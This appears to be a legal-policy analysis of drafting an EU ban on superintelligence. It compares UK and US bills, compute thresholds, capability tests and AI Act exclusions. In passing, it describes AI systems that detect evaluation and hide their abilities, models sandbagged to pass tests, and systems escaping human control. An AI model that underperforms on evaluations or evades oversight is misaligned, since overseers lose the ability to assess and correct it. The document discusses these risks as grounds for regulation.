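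A superintelligence ban is unlikely to pass as quickly as the nudification ban, which was part of a bill with a deadline and required fairly little of the largest AI companies. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann observed that most large general-purpose systems, including ChatGPT and Claude, already had safeguards against this kind of content. A superintelligence ban would forbid what several of those companies say they are trying to build.

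The harm had also already happened. The preamble justifies the new entries by citing the "deployment and widespread use" of the tools, and legislators could point to thousands of pictures and a famous chatbot. Entry (ba) has identifiable victims who can testify to what was done to them, while superintelligence has none. The episode is therefore evidence that the EU reacts quickly to a scandal, but not that it will prohibit something based on a forecast. Eleven months from scandal to ban is fast for the EU, but that speed would not help if the first serious incident were the one the ban was meant to prevent.

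A ban that passes quickly may still take time to work. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, the day the ban took effect. The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The European Commission had sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about how they were keeping such tools from spreading. One day is too short to judge any law, but the operators had known the date since July.

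The form of the ban may be more useful to drafters than its history. They could adapt its rule on missing safeguards to forbid supplying any AI system whose capabilities make loss of human control reasonably foreseeable, unless the provider has adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it. If the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence are right that nobody knows how to control such a system, no provider could meet that condition today. The rule would therefore work as a ban for now, but any provider that solved the control problem could supply its system. This is close to the statement's demand for proof of safety before development, although it leaves out the demand for public support.

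A conditional ban on superintelligence would also be easier to defend in court than an absolute one. The legislators accepted that the nudification ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but called it proportionate, partly because providers of general tools need only add safeguards. Opponents of a superintelligence ban could fairly reply that if nobody can meet the condition, the ban is in effect absolute.

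Three parts of the borrowed wording would need changing. First, adequacy depends partly on the state of the art, so a provider might argue that it had used the best control methods available, even if they were poor. The drafter would have to state that this is no defence unless the methods work. Second, the word "reproducible" is a problem because a regulator can test a photo editor by making the same request a hundred times, but cannot safely do the same with a system that might escape. Third, the duty to correct reported misuse assumes that someone will still be able to correct it.

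Even with those repairs, the entry would apply only when a company supplied or used the system. To stop anyone from building it, the drafter would also have to remove the assurance about developing capabilities. The nudification ban is fairly easy to apply partly because a regulator can look at a picture and decide whether it qualifies, whereas no single output will show that a system is superintelligent.

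## Defining the banned systems by what they can do

A ban on superintelligence has to tell laboratories which systems they may not build. The use-based entries in Article 5 are of little help, but campaigners and legislators elsewhere have already tried to write the missing definition. Their texts use four methods, sometimes several at once:

- outcome: the law describes the danger itself, such as a system that humans cannot control;
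- tested capability: the law sets a level of performance that no system may reach;
- precursors: the law lists capabilities, techniques or resources that lead towards superintelligence;
- training compute: the law limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model.

An ideal definition would cover the dangerous systems and no others, and would let developers find out in advance whether a project was legal. None of the four methods produces a definition that does both.

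### A UK bill against systems that could defeat the state

The purest definition by outcome is in the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped with the text. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026.

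ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention how intelligent the system must be, so a system better at physics than any living physicist would be legal if it could not overcome these authorities. A much less intelligent system that could overcome them might be banned.

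The draft makes it a crime to:

- develop such a system, or facilitate its development, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk;
- deploy or operate one intentionally;
- work intentionally on automating AI research, whether or not a superintelligence results.

An individual could go to prison for life for any of these offences. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to confiscate the model, code and equipment involved and normally have them destroyed. Good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code would not be a defence for developers.

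The bill has little prospect of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short case for new legislation. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that the MPs and peers who asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it included 15 former ministers. The government refused, saying that the bill was not the right approach, and bills from individual members very rarely pass without government support, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. But the government was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The bill's second reading, the first full debate, was set for 13 November.

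Sobel has also argued for a separate amendment on emergency powers. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, "escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This looks like a higher bar than the bill's, because a system would have to be able to do all three.

### A US bill against human-level AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. One focuses on outcomes, much as the UK bill does, and covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The other covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or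 tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

The bill's definition based on human performance sets a low bar. It would cover AI that equals humans on many cognitive tasks, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all of them. Most researchers would call the AI covered by the bill artificial general intelligence, and would expect it to arrive before superintelligence.

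The bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine. Deployment within a company would also count. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before release.

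People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. As in the UK bill, recklessness would be enough for a conviction.

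According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' worries, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In November, Casar suggested that the new Congress pass a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The skinny bill would need careful drafting, because the present bill uses that term once and, as *Reason* points out, never defines it.

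### Whether developers could know they were breaking the law

Lawyers object to any ban defined by outcome because nobody can tell in advance whether they are breaking it. A company about to train a model knows how many chips it will use and what data it has collected, but not whether the finished model could overpower the police, and it may not know this even after training. The only conclusive proof would be the catastrophe itself, and prosecution would then be too late to prevent it.

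This uncertainty hurts honest developers, whose own lawyers can't tell them clearly what is legal, and helps dishonest ones. A company's lawyers would look for a way round any law, and if the law defined banned systems by outcome, they could always argue that their particular model was never going to escape anyone's control. Some of the people who make this objection support a ban, and want campaigners to name the thresholds and capabilities they would prohibit so that the law would hold up against corporate lawyers.

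Campaigners reply that a slogan need not be as precise as a statute. People in the United States campaigned for an "assault weapons ban", and the resulting 1994 law named particular guns, listed features and limited magazines to ten rounds. But that law also shows why campaigners are reluctant to rely on lists alone. Critics complained that many of the listed features were cosmetic, while more powerful hunting rifles remained legal. Nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence, so nobody can list every way of doing it. A general description of the outcome would at least cover methods the drafters had not thought of.

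To convict a developer of recklessness under ControlAI's draft, prosecutors would have to show a substantial risk that the work could produce a superintelligence or help produce one, and that the developer went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. They would not have to show that anybody had built a superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to publish precautions for developers to follow, such as filtering certain material out of training data. A developer who ignored a relevant precaution would normally count as reckless.

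The draft would also let the Home Secretary order a company to stop work for up to six months at a time if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of certain skills, even if the company had broken no law. Some developers would therefore find out through an official letter, rather than a trial, that their system was too close to that level. People who accidentally produced something dangerous despite taking the prescribed measures could report it under a scheme meant to let them do so without fear of prosecution.

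These provisions answer much of the objection, but not all of it. Developers who followed every published precaution could still be guilty, because the court must also consider what else they did and which warnings they ignored. An individual who claimed not to have known would have to prove that they did not intend to take part in an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Courts regularly judge whether conduct was reasonable, for instance in workplace safety cases. They have much less experience of deciding whether a risk of creating superintelligence was "substantial", and leading researchers disagree about that.

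So the objection seems strong against a law that specifies only an outcome, but weaker if the law also includes rules a developer can follow. What those rules refer to then matters a great deal.

### Capability tests and the Act's "high-impact capabilities"

A legislature could make the law more certain by forbidding any system that reached a set score on specified tests. Laboratories already test their models constantly, and a regulator could repeat the tests. The US bill takes a similar approach by comparing systems with human performance, but it specifies no tests, so a court would have to decide which humans and which tasks to use.

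The EU AI Act already has a capability standard, "high-impact capabilities", which covers models that match or exceed the most advanced on record. Under Article 51, regulators must assess these capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, and the European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

This standard is relative, and it rises as AI improves. That makes sense for imposing duties, since the strictest ones always fall on the leading companies, but it makes much less sense for a ban. A law against models with high-impact capabilities would forbid each year's leading models, even if they were harmless. A drafter could delete the word "match" and ban only models that exceeded the best on record, but this would stop AI from advancing past its present level. Some campaigners would welcome that, but it would ban AI progress in general.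 A drafter who wanted to ban only superintelligence would need a fixed standard, which the Act does not supply.

Even a fixed standard would depend on accurate test results. A system that can detect when it is being evaluated, like the one in the European Commission's guidelines, might hide its abilities as well as its intentions. A ban on high scores would also give developers, who usually want high scores, a reason to prefer low ones. They could lower a model's score by testing it without its best tools or with too little computing time.

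ControlAI deals with this by treating test results as evidence, but not as conclusive. Under its draft, an improvement in a dangerous skill is "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase. That would make the law harder to cheat, but developers would again have to guess what an expert witness might say.

### Lists of precursors

Both bills try to stop superintelligence early by restricting the steps that lead to it. ControlAI's draft divides precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants". Compute is the only resource on the list so far, and the government would monitor its large suppliers. Automated AI research is the only accelerant, and it would be a crime in itself. The four skills are:

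- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- acquiring enough money to buy infrastructure, services or staff;
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed drones.

The draft counts a skill only if the AI system can exercise it "independently", without meaningful human direction of the important steps. This limit is sensible because a system that carries out such projects by itself is much closer to being uncontrollable than one that helps a person with them.

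But the draft treats any work designed to materially improve one of these skills as facilitating the development of superintelligence. Suppose a security company trains an AI agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that the company can repair the weaknesses. The agent could break in just as easily without permission. Read literally, the draft would expose the company's staff to life imprisonment, and good intentions would be no defence. A firm that trained an agent to trade shares profitably without supervision could have the same problem. Prosecutors might well decline to charge either company, but the draft does not require them to.

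The US list is even broader. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The exact wording of these traits would matter a great deal, because even a poker program deceives humans.

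Reason's main complaint is that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories have today. The sponsors themselves said when they announced the bill that current models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. It is debatable whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers automating research.

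A press release does not settle what a statute means, and Sanders and Casar may not mind this result, since they want to pause advanced AI anyway. But it creates a problem in their bill, because they present the pause as temporary and the ban as permanent. If every leading model has a forbidden trait, the permanent ban covers most of what the temporary pause was supposed to cover, and the new department would have few advanced systems left to approve. The sponsors would presumably answer that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but it would be difficult to remove a model's ability to do AI research without also removing its ability to write software.

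In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI leaders Leahy and Alfour support national bans on superintelligence because no country gains from a system that nobody can control. They describe precursors as useful in war, science and business, citing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. They therefore want countries to restrict precursors through international agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined. ControlAI's UK bill fits awkwardly with this position, because it would make automated AI research a crime in Britain three months after becoming law, whatever other countries did.

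### Limits on training compute

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* avoids most of these arguments by limiting the number of operations used in training. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed it in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

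The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous, which is worse than the expense of one set too low. They also expected better methods to make models trained at the limit more capable every year. By their figures, some strong models of 2025 already exceeded it: DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They considered the limit enforceable because advanced AI training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor.

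The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times the draft treaty's limit. A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can try to show that it doesn't. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

Developers can estimate in advance which side of these lines a model will fall on. The usual rule for a language model is:

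training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

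6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36 times the draft treaty's limit. With the same training data, a model would need fewer than about 111 billion parameters to stay under the EU threshold and fewer than about 11 billion for the treaty's limit. A company can do this calculation before it rents any chips, so a compute limit answers the lawyers' objection better than any other method.

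Compute is a poor proxy for capability. The example above is about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024. That model is well over the EU threshold, yet today's leading models are far more capable. More compute generally produces a better model if nothing else changes, but training methods change all the time.

Leahy and Alfour illustrate this with figures from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. Training GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, may have cost about $43,000, while training an equivalent model now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less. Part of the saving comes from cheaper computing, so the number of operations needed has fallen by less than the cost. A fixed limit on operations would still have become much more permissive over those years.

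Developers can also get more capability without a larger training run. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation), which Leahy and Alfour say Chinese companies have used to copy American models. They can also give a finished model more time to reason, connect it to tools, or set many copies to work together. Separately, the formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in some models are a fraction of the total.

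The treaty proposal acknowledges that new development methods could make it less effective, and it would let governments adjust the limits. It would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, so that the limits did not become obsolete too quickly. These restrictions make the proposal more coherent, but they require someone to decide which research advances AI towards superintelligence, and counting operations was supposed to avoid that kind of judgment.

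### Three systems under the four methods

The differences are easier to see if one applies each method to the same three systems.

The first is a leading general-purpose model of late 2026. It can do long software projects, find security flaws and help with AI research, and its training presumably took well over 10^25 operations.

Another example is a specialised model that only designs proteins for a drug company's scientists. If it has 10 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, its training took 6 × 10^22 operations.

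Finally, imagine a future system that could escape human control but was trained by a much more efficient method. Training took 9 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of the total in the worked example.

| Would the text cover it? | Leading model of late 2026 | Protein-design model | Future system trained with less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (UK definition) | Probably not | No | Yes, but perhaps nobody could prove it in time |
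| Tested capability (US comparison with humans) | Arguably yes | No | Yes, if it shows its real abilities |
| Precursors (US list) | Yes, on the sponsors' own description | Possibly, because of biological weapons | Yes, if it has a listed trait |
| Precursors (UK list) | Not the existing model, but probably much of the work on its successor | Probably not, because people direct it | Yes, if its developers automated their research or worked to improve a listed skill |
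| Compute (draft treaty) | Yes for a new training run, no for continued use | Only with a requirement for approval | Only with a requirement for approval |
| Compute (EU threshold, if it were a ban) | Yes | No, because it is not general-purpose | No |

The UK definition gives the most sensible answers, but it is ambiguous. A current model that helped criminals attack hospitals and avoid arrest might arguably "circumvent" the police. The draft does not specify whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. Sobel told Parliament he was worried about a "rogue power" able to seize critical infrastructure, which suggests something well beyond today's models, but a court would start with the words of the statute.

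Whether a protein model is banned can depend on a single word in the definition. The US bill could cover a tool that designs proteins for medicines, because the tool might also help someone design a toxin and the bill requires only one forbidden trait. Casar, however, said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The UK draft would probably not cover the same tool, because the tool does not work independently. The draft treaty's limits apply regardless of a model's purpose, so a protein model ten times larger, trained on twice as much data, would be over the limit at 1.2 × 10^24 operations even if it could only design proteins.

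The efficient future system matters most of the three because it is the only one a superintelligence ban must cover. A ban at the EU threshold would miss it by a factor of eleven. The draft treaty would at least require its developers to ask for approval, which would give the authorities a chance to notice it. If training became another hundred times more efficient, the system would need only 9 × 10^21 operations and would escape that requirement too.

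Based on these results, the US precursor list covers far too much, and a compute limit covers too much now and may cover too little later. A definition based on capability tests is only as accurate as the tests. The outcome definition covers roughly the right systems but gives developers and regulators the least warning.

A drafter of a new Article 5 entry would therefore do better to combine these methods than to choose one. The entry could define the banned systems by outcome, so that the ban would cover unforeseen routes to superintelligence. It could use training compute to decide which developers must have their models tested, and treat the test results as evidence, as ControlAI does. The Act's presumption about high-impact capabilities is a useful model, because crossing a compute threshold triggers an inquiry but doesn't settle its result. Limiting the entry to general-purpose AI would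 exclude protein-design systems, and the drafter could add the nudification ban's condition about adequate safeguards.

Such an entry would still need a way to cover small training runs, perhaps by letting a regulator demand tests whenever it had reason to suspect a dangerous capability. It would also depend on tests that nobody can run until at least part of the system exists. That may be acceptable in a law about selling AI systems, but a law against creating superintelligence has to apply during development.

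## Banning development rather than sale or use

A ban that applied only once superintelligence was sold or used might come too late. The AI Act deliberately applies from that point, following what the European Commission calls its "market-based logic". A drafter who wants to ban building superintelligence needs to know when the Act begins to restrict developers, and whether the EU has the power to restrict them earlier.

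### The exclusions for research and development

Article 2 of the Act contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its release or first use. Article 2(6) exempts finished AI that scientists use as a tool, as long as its makers developed it and put it into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

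Article 2(8) is the main obstacle to a development ban. It exempts research and development carried out before an AI system is placed on the market or put into service. The European Commission accepts that developers may experiment in the laboratory with techniques that would count as unlawful manipulation in a consumer product, and the same exemption would let them train a superintelligence.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary on companies' in-house use of AI, says it is less clear whether the exclusion covers every stage of development. Development usually runs from planning and small experiments through pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, to post-training, which refines its behaviour. The word "any" in the exclusion suggests that all these stages are exempt.

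Testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment, is not exempt. The European Commission gives the example of a municipality trying out facial recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. A company that gave an unreleased AI agent access to the open internet to see what it would do might lose the exclusion for the same reason. The Act would then cover one of the more dangerous moments in development, but not the training that came before it.

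The exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) is probably a smaller loophole than it looks. Pistillo points out that scientific research must be the AI's only purpose, both when a company develops it and when the company puts it into service. A company could say that building a system to cure diseases or discover new physics is science, but a general-purpose model that also answers customers' questions would not qualify. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and AI that a company uses for product-oriented research falls under the Act as soon as it is in service.

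The Act defines neither scientific research nor product research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. Applied to AI, this would make both scale and purpose relevant. For example, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw looks like scientific research, while finding ways to get more work out of a data centre's chips looks like product research.

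The borrowed test has problems, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, EU data protection law treats even applied and privately funded research as scientific, and a discovery made for its own sake may later be used in a commercial model. Article 2(6) also leaves a gap because it refers to AI systems "or" models. A company might put its general-purpose model inside a system built only for research and argue that the system qualifies even though the model does not.

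If courts adopted the REACH test, developers of a superintelligence would have trouble meeting it, because the test requires controlled conditions and nobody can control such a system. But a court would have to accept that argument, and a laboratory that wanted to go ahead would have arguments of its own. Researchers and companies have asked the EU for clearer guidance on the research exemptions, according to the Commission's Interoperable Europe site.

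### A laboratory that keeps its model to itself

The hardest case is a company that trains a powerful model and never lets anyone outside use it. Companies already keep models internal for a while before release. Pistillo reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and that the evaluators at METR estimated in early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. A company could also decide never to release a model if the model were worth more for designing better AI than as a product. OpenAI has said it wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

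The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo reads this as covering a company that makes a system available to its own staff in the EU. An AI system meets the Act's definition whether customers or employees use it, and its intended purpose is the use its provider specifies, which can be internal. The company would also be the system's deployer.

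The European Commission interprets "putting into service" as covering "in-house development and deployment", and gives the example of a public authority that develops its own system for predicting benefit fraud and then deploys it. The Future of Privacy Forum finds this hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), because the Act then seems to both cover in-house development and exclude it. The Commission most likely meant development followed by deployment, since its example involves both. On that reading, a company that trained a model would be outside the Act until its staff started using it.

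If this reading is right, a new entry built on Article 5's three standard acts would prohibit a company in the EU from using a superintelligent system even privately, including to design the next one. The ban would not cover the period from the start of training to the first internal use.

It is hard to tell when that gap ends. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's report that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" during late-stage training. This could count as testing an unfinished model, which Article 2(8) permits, or as having already put it into service. A company facing a ban would presumably call it testing. The prohibition on use does not settle the matter, because the European Commission takes use to begin only after a system has been placed on the market or put into service.

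The Act covers general-purpose AI models when a provider places them on the market, but unlike its rules for AI systems, it has no separate provision for putting a model into service. Recital 97 partly fills this gap. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo finds this persuasive for in-house use because a model can do little work until somebody connects it to software, data and tools. Reading the Act the other way would also oddly cover the weaker AI that companies use internally while exempting the strongest.

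But the same recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts a company's own model from the duties on models if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) concludes that a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential in this sense or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes the code for a company's commercial chatbot might well be essential to that product, while one that only runs speculative experiments might not be.

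The recital then states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which seems to cancel the exemption for the models that matter most here. Its next sentence, however, excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. A recital can help a court interpret a law, but it can't override the law's articles. The guidelines aren't binding either, although the Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on them.

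Article 5 covers only systems, so the dispute over models matters only if the new entry covers models too. Suppose the entry forbade supplying or using superintelligent systems, in the same terms as the existing prohibitions. It would probably apply to a laboratory in the EU as follows.

| What the company does | Would the entry apply? |
|---|---|
| Trains the model and tests it on isolated computers | No, because Article 2(8) exempts this work |
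| Lets the model act on the open internet to see what it can do | Perhaps, if this counts as testing in real-world conditions |
| Gives its engineers a system built on the model to write product code | Probably, as putting a system into service for own use |
| Has the system design and train a more capable successor for sale | Probably, because this is product-oriented research |
| Puts the model in a purpose-built system that does only basic science | Unclear, because Article 2(6) might exempt the system |
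| Stores the finished model without running it | No |

Pistillo concludes that it remains unclear whether the Act applies to in-house use. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Christoph Winter, general editor of the *Cambridge Commentary* on the Act, thinks many of its rules on frontier AI have more than one reasonable reading. A drafter who wants to prohibit the private use of superintelligence should therefore write that into the entry instead of relying on a disputed definition, because courts tend to resolve doubts about a prohibition in favour of the accused.

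### Defence and national security

Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose, not the organisation. A private contractor that builds a system only for an army is exempt, but if the police later use it for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The European Commission adds that a system with both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act. A company that sold the same general-purpose AI to hospitals and a defence ministry could not claim the exclusion for the whole product.

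A government with a secret programme to build superintelligence for its armed forces could claim the military exemption, and so could the companies working on the programme, as long as they kept the system out of their other business. This would seriously weaken a ban, since a system that escaped from a military laboratory would be no safer than one that escaped from a commercial one.

Negotiators settled the Act's national security exclusion in the last stage of talks, according to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. The blog warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. The Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against anything that could seriously destabilise a country. An uncontrolled superintelligence would surely be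 such a threat. A government could therefore cite national security to justify either banning superintelligence or building it.

The EU could not simply delete the exclusion in Article 2(3). The Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state, and recital 24 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) cites this provision to justify the exclusion. Still, the exclusion may be wider than the treaty requires. The Court has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by showing that it acted to protect national security, and Verfassungsblog raises the possibility of a ruling that brings the Act into line with such case law. The EU might be able to cover private contractors, but probably not the armed forces.

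### Whether the EU may ban making something

The EU can legislate only where its treaties empower it to, and they give it no general power to ban dangerous technologies. Most of Article 5 rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the internal market. The exceptions are certain limits on police use of biometrics and crime prediction, which rest on the EU's power over data protection. A ban on superintelligence would not concern personal data, so it would need to rest on Article 114 or another treaty provision.

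The leading case on the limits of this power is *Tobacco Advertising* (C-376/98), which the Court of Justice decided in 2000. In a 1998 directive, the EU had banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. It relied on its internal-market power because the treaty did not let it harmonise national health laws as such. Germany challenged the directive, and the Court struck it down, holding that the predecessor of Article 114 was not a general power to regulate the market. A law based on it must genuinely aim to improve the market's functioning, by removing obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. The EU may act against future obstacles if they are likely to arise, but an abstract risk of them is not enough.

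The Court accepted that the EU could ban tobacco advertisements in newspapers and magazines, because these cross borders and conflicting national rules would hinder them. But it found that banning advertisements on posters, or on café parasols and ashtrays, did nothing to help trade in those items. The directive also failed to guarantee that products complying with it could circulate freely. The Court did not object to the EU's interest in health, which can be a decisive reason for what a law contains once the law meets the conditions for using the internal-market power. The EU passed a narrower advertising ban in 2003, and the Court upheld it in 2006.

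In *Swedish Match* (C-210/03), decided in 2004, the Court allowed the EU to ban an entire product, snus, which is moist tobacco that people place under the lip. Some member states had banned it or were about to, so the EU prohibited its marketing everywhere except Sweden, which had negotiated an exemption when it joined. A Swedish manufacturer argued that abolishing a market could not improve it. The Court disagreed, because national rules on tobacco were diverging, and harmonising them can include prohibiting a product, either provisionally or permanently. A provisional prohibition would suit a superintelligence ban meant to last only until scientists agree that development is safe.

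The two judgments together suggest that the EU could prohibit the sale of superintelligent systems if national laws on them were diverging or likely to diverge. AI services cross borders more easily than cigarettes do, so conflicting national bans would obstruct trade. For now, the EU would have to show that its member states were likely to pass such bans, and the bills in London and Washington do not count. If campaigners persuaded one or two member states to legislate, they would strengthen both the legal and the political case for an EU prohibition.

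The AI Act might make a national ban on development harder. Its first recital, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, describes the Act as a uniform framework for the "development" of AI systems as well as their supply and use. It also says that member states may not restrict development unless the Act authorises them to. A national government could answer that Article 2(8) leaves development outside the Act, so there are no EU rules on it for a national ban to contradict. The government's argument seems stronger, since an article outranks a recital, but the doubt might deter some legislators.

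Neither tobacco case settles whether the EU may forbid making something. The snus ban applies to placing the product on the market, and Sweden still makes a lot of it. A laboratory that trained a superintelligent model for its own use would not be trading in it. An opponent of a ban on development could therefore compare the model to the parasols in *Tobacco Advertising* and argue that forbidding it would not help anyone trade in AI.

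Other EU laws are more encouraging for supporters of a development ban. In *British American Tobacco* (C-491/01), decided in 2002, the Court considered limits on tar and nicotine that applied to cigarettes manufactured in the EU even if the maker meant to export all of them. It upheld the limits, partly because exported cigarettes could find their way back illegally and undermine the rules on what people could sell in the EU. REACH, which also rests on the internal-market power, lets the EU prohibit the manufacture of dangerous chemicals and not just their sale or use. (It exempts scientific research from these prohibitions, though, much as the AI Act does.)

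The argument from circumvention is strong when applied by analogy to AI. A ban on selling superintelligent systems would be easy to undermine if companies could lawfully keep finished ones in their laboratories. A stolen model fits on a few hard drives and can be copied in hours, whereas smuggling cigarettes back into the EU takes lorries. A development ban would protect the sales ban, and that is a recognised reason for using Article 114.

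The weakness of this argument is that it treats a ban on building superintelligence as mainly a way to stop illegal sales. Nobody calls for the ban mainly for that reason, and a court might notice. The EU would have a better chance if it prohibited development, supply and use together, explained how national bans were likely to diverge, and guaranteed free movement for AI that the ban did not cover. A law that forbade only training, and only in laboratories that sold nothing, would be much easier to challenge.

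If Article 114 proved insufficient, the EU could turn to Article 352, which lets it pursue the treaties' objectives where they give it no specific power to do so. Every member government would have to agree and the Parliament would have to consent, so a single country with a promising AI company could block the ban.

### Cloning and animal-tested cosmetics

European law already contains two prohibitions, one concerning human cloning and the other animal testing, that apply before anything is sold. Neither mentions AI, so they are only analogies here.

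Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires respect, in medicine and biology, for "the prohibition of the reproductive cloning of human beings". This forbids creating a cloned person, whatever the purpose. The Charter also protects scientific research from constraint, in Article 13, so it evidently treats free research as compatible with forbidding one particular result.

The Charter's ban on cloning binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It does not create criminal offences for private clinics or give the EU new powers. The EU has done little about cloning beyond denying it patents and research funding, and has left punishment to national law. An equivalent Charter article on superintelligence would therefore state a principle that others would have to enforce.

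A 1998 protocol from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, prohibits any intervention "seeking to create" a human being genetically identical to another. This wording is more useful because it covers failed attempts. A superintelligence ban would also have to cover them, because a successful attempt might leave nobody able to prosecute.

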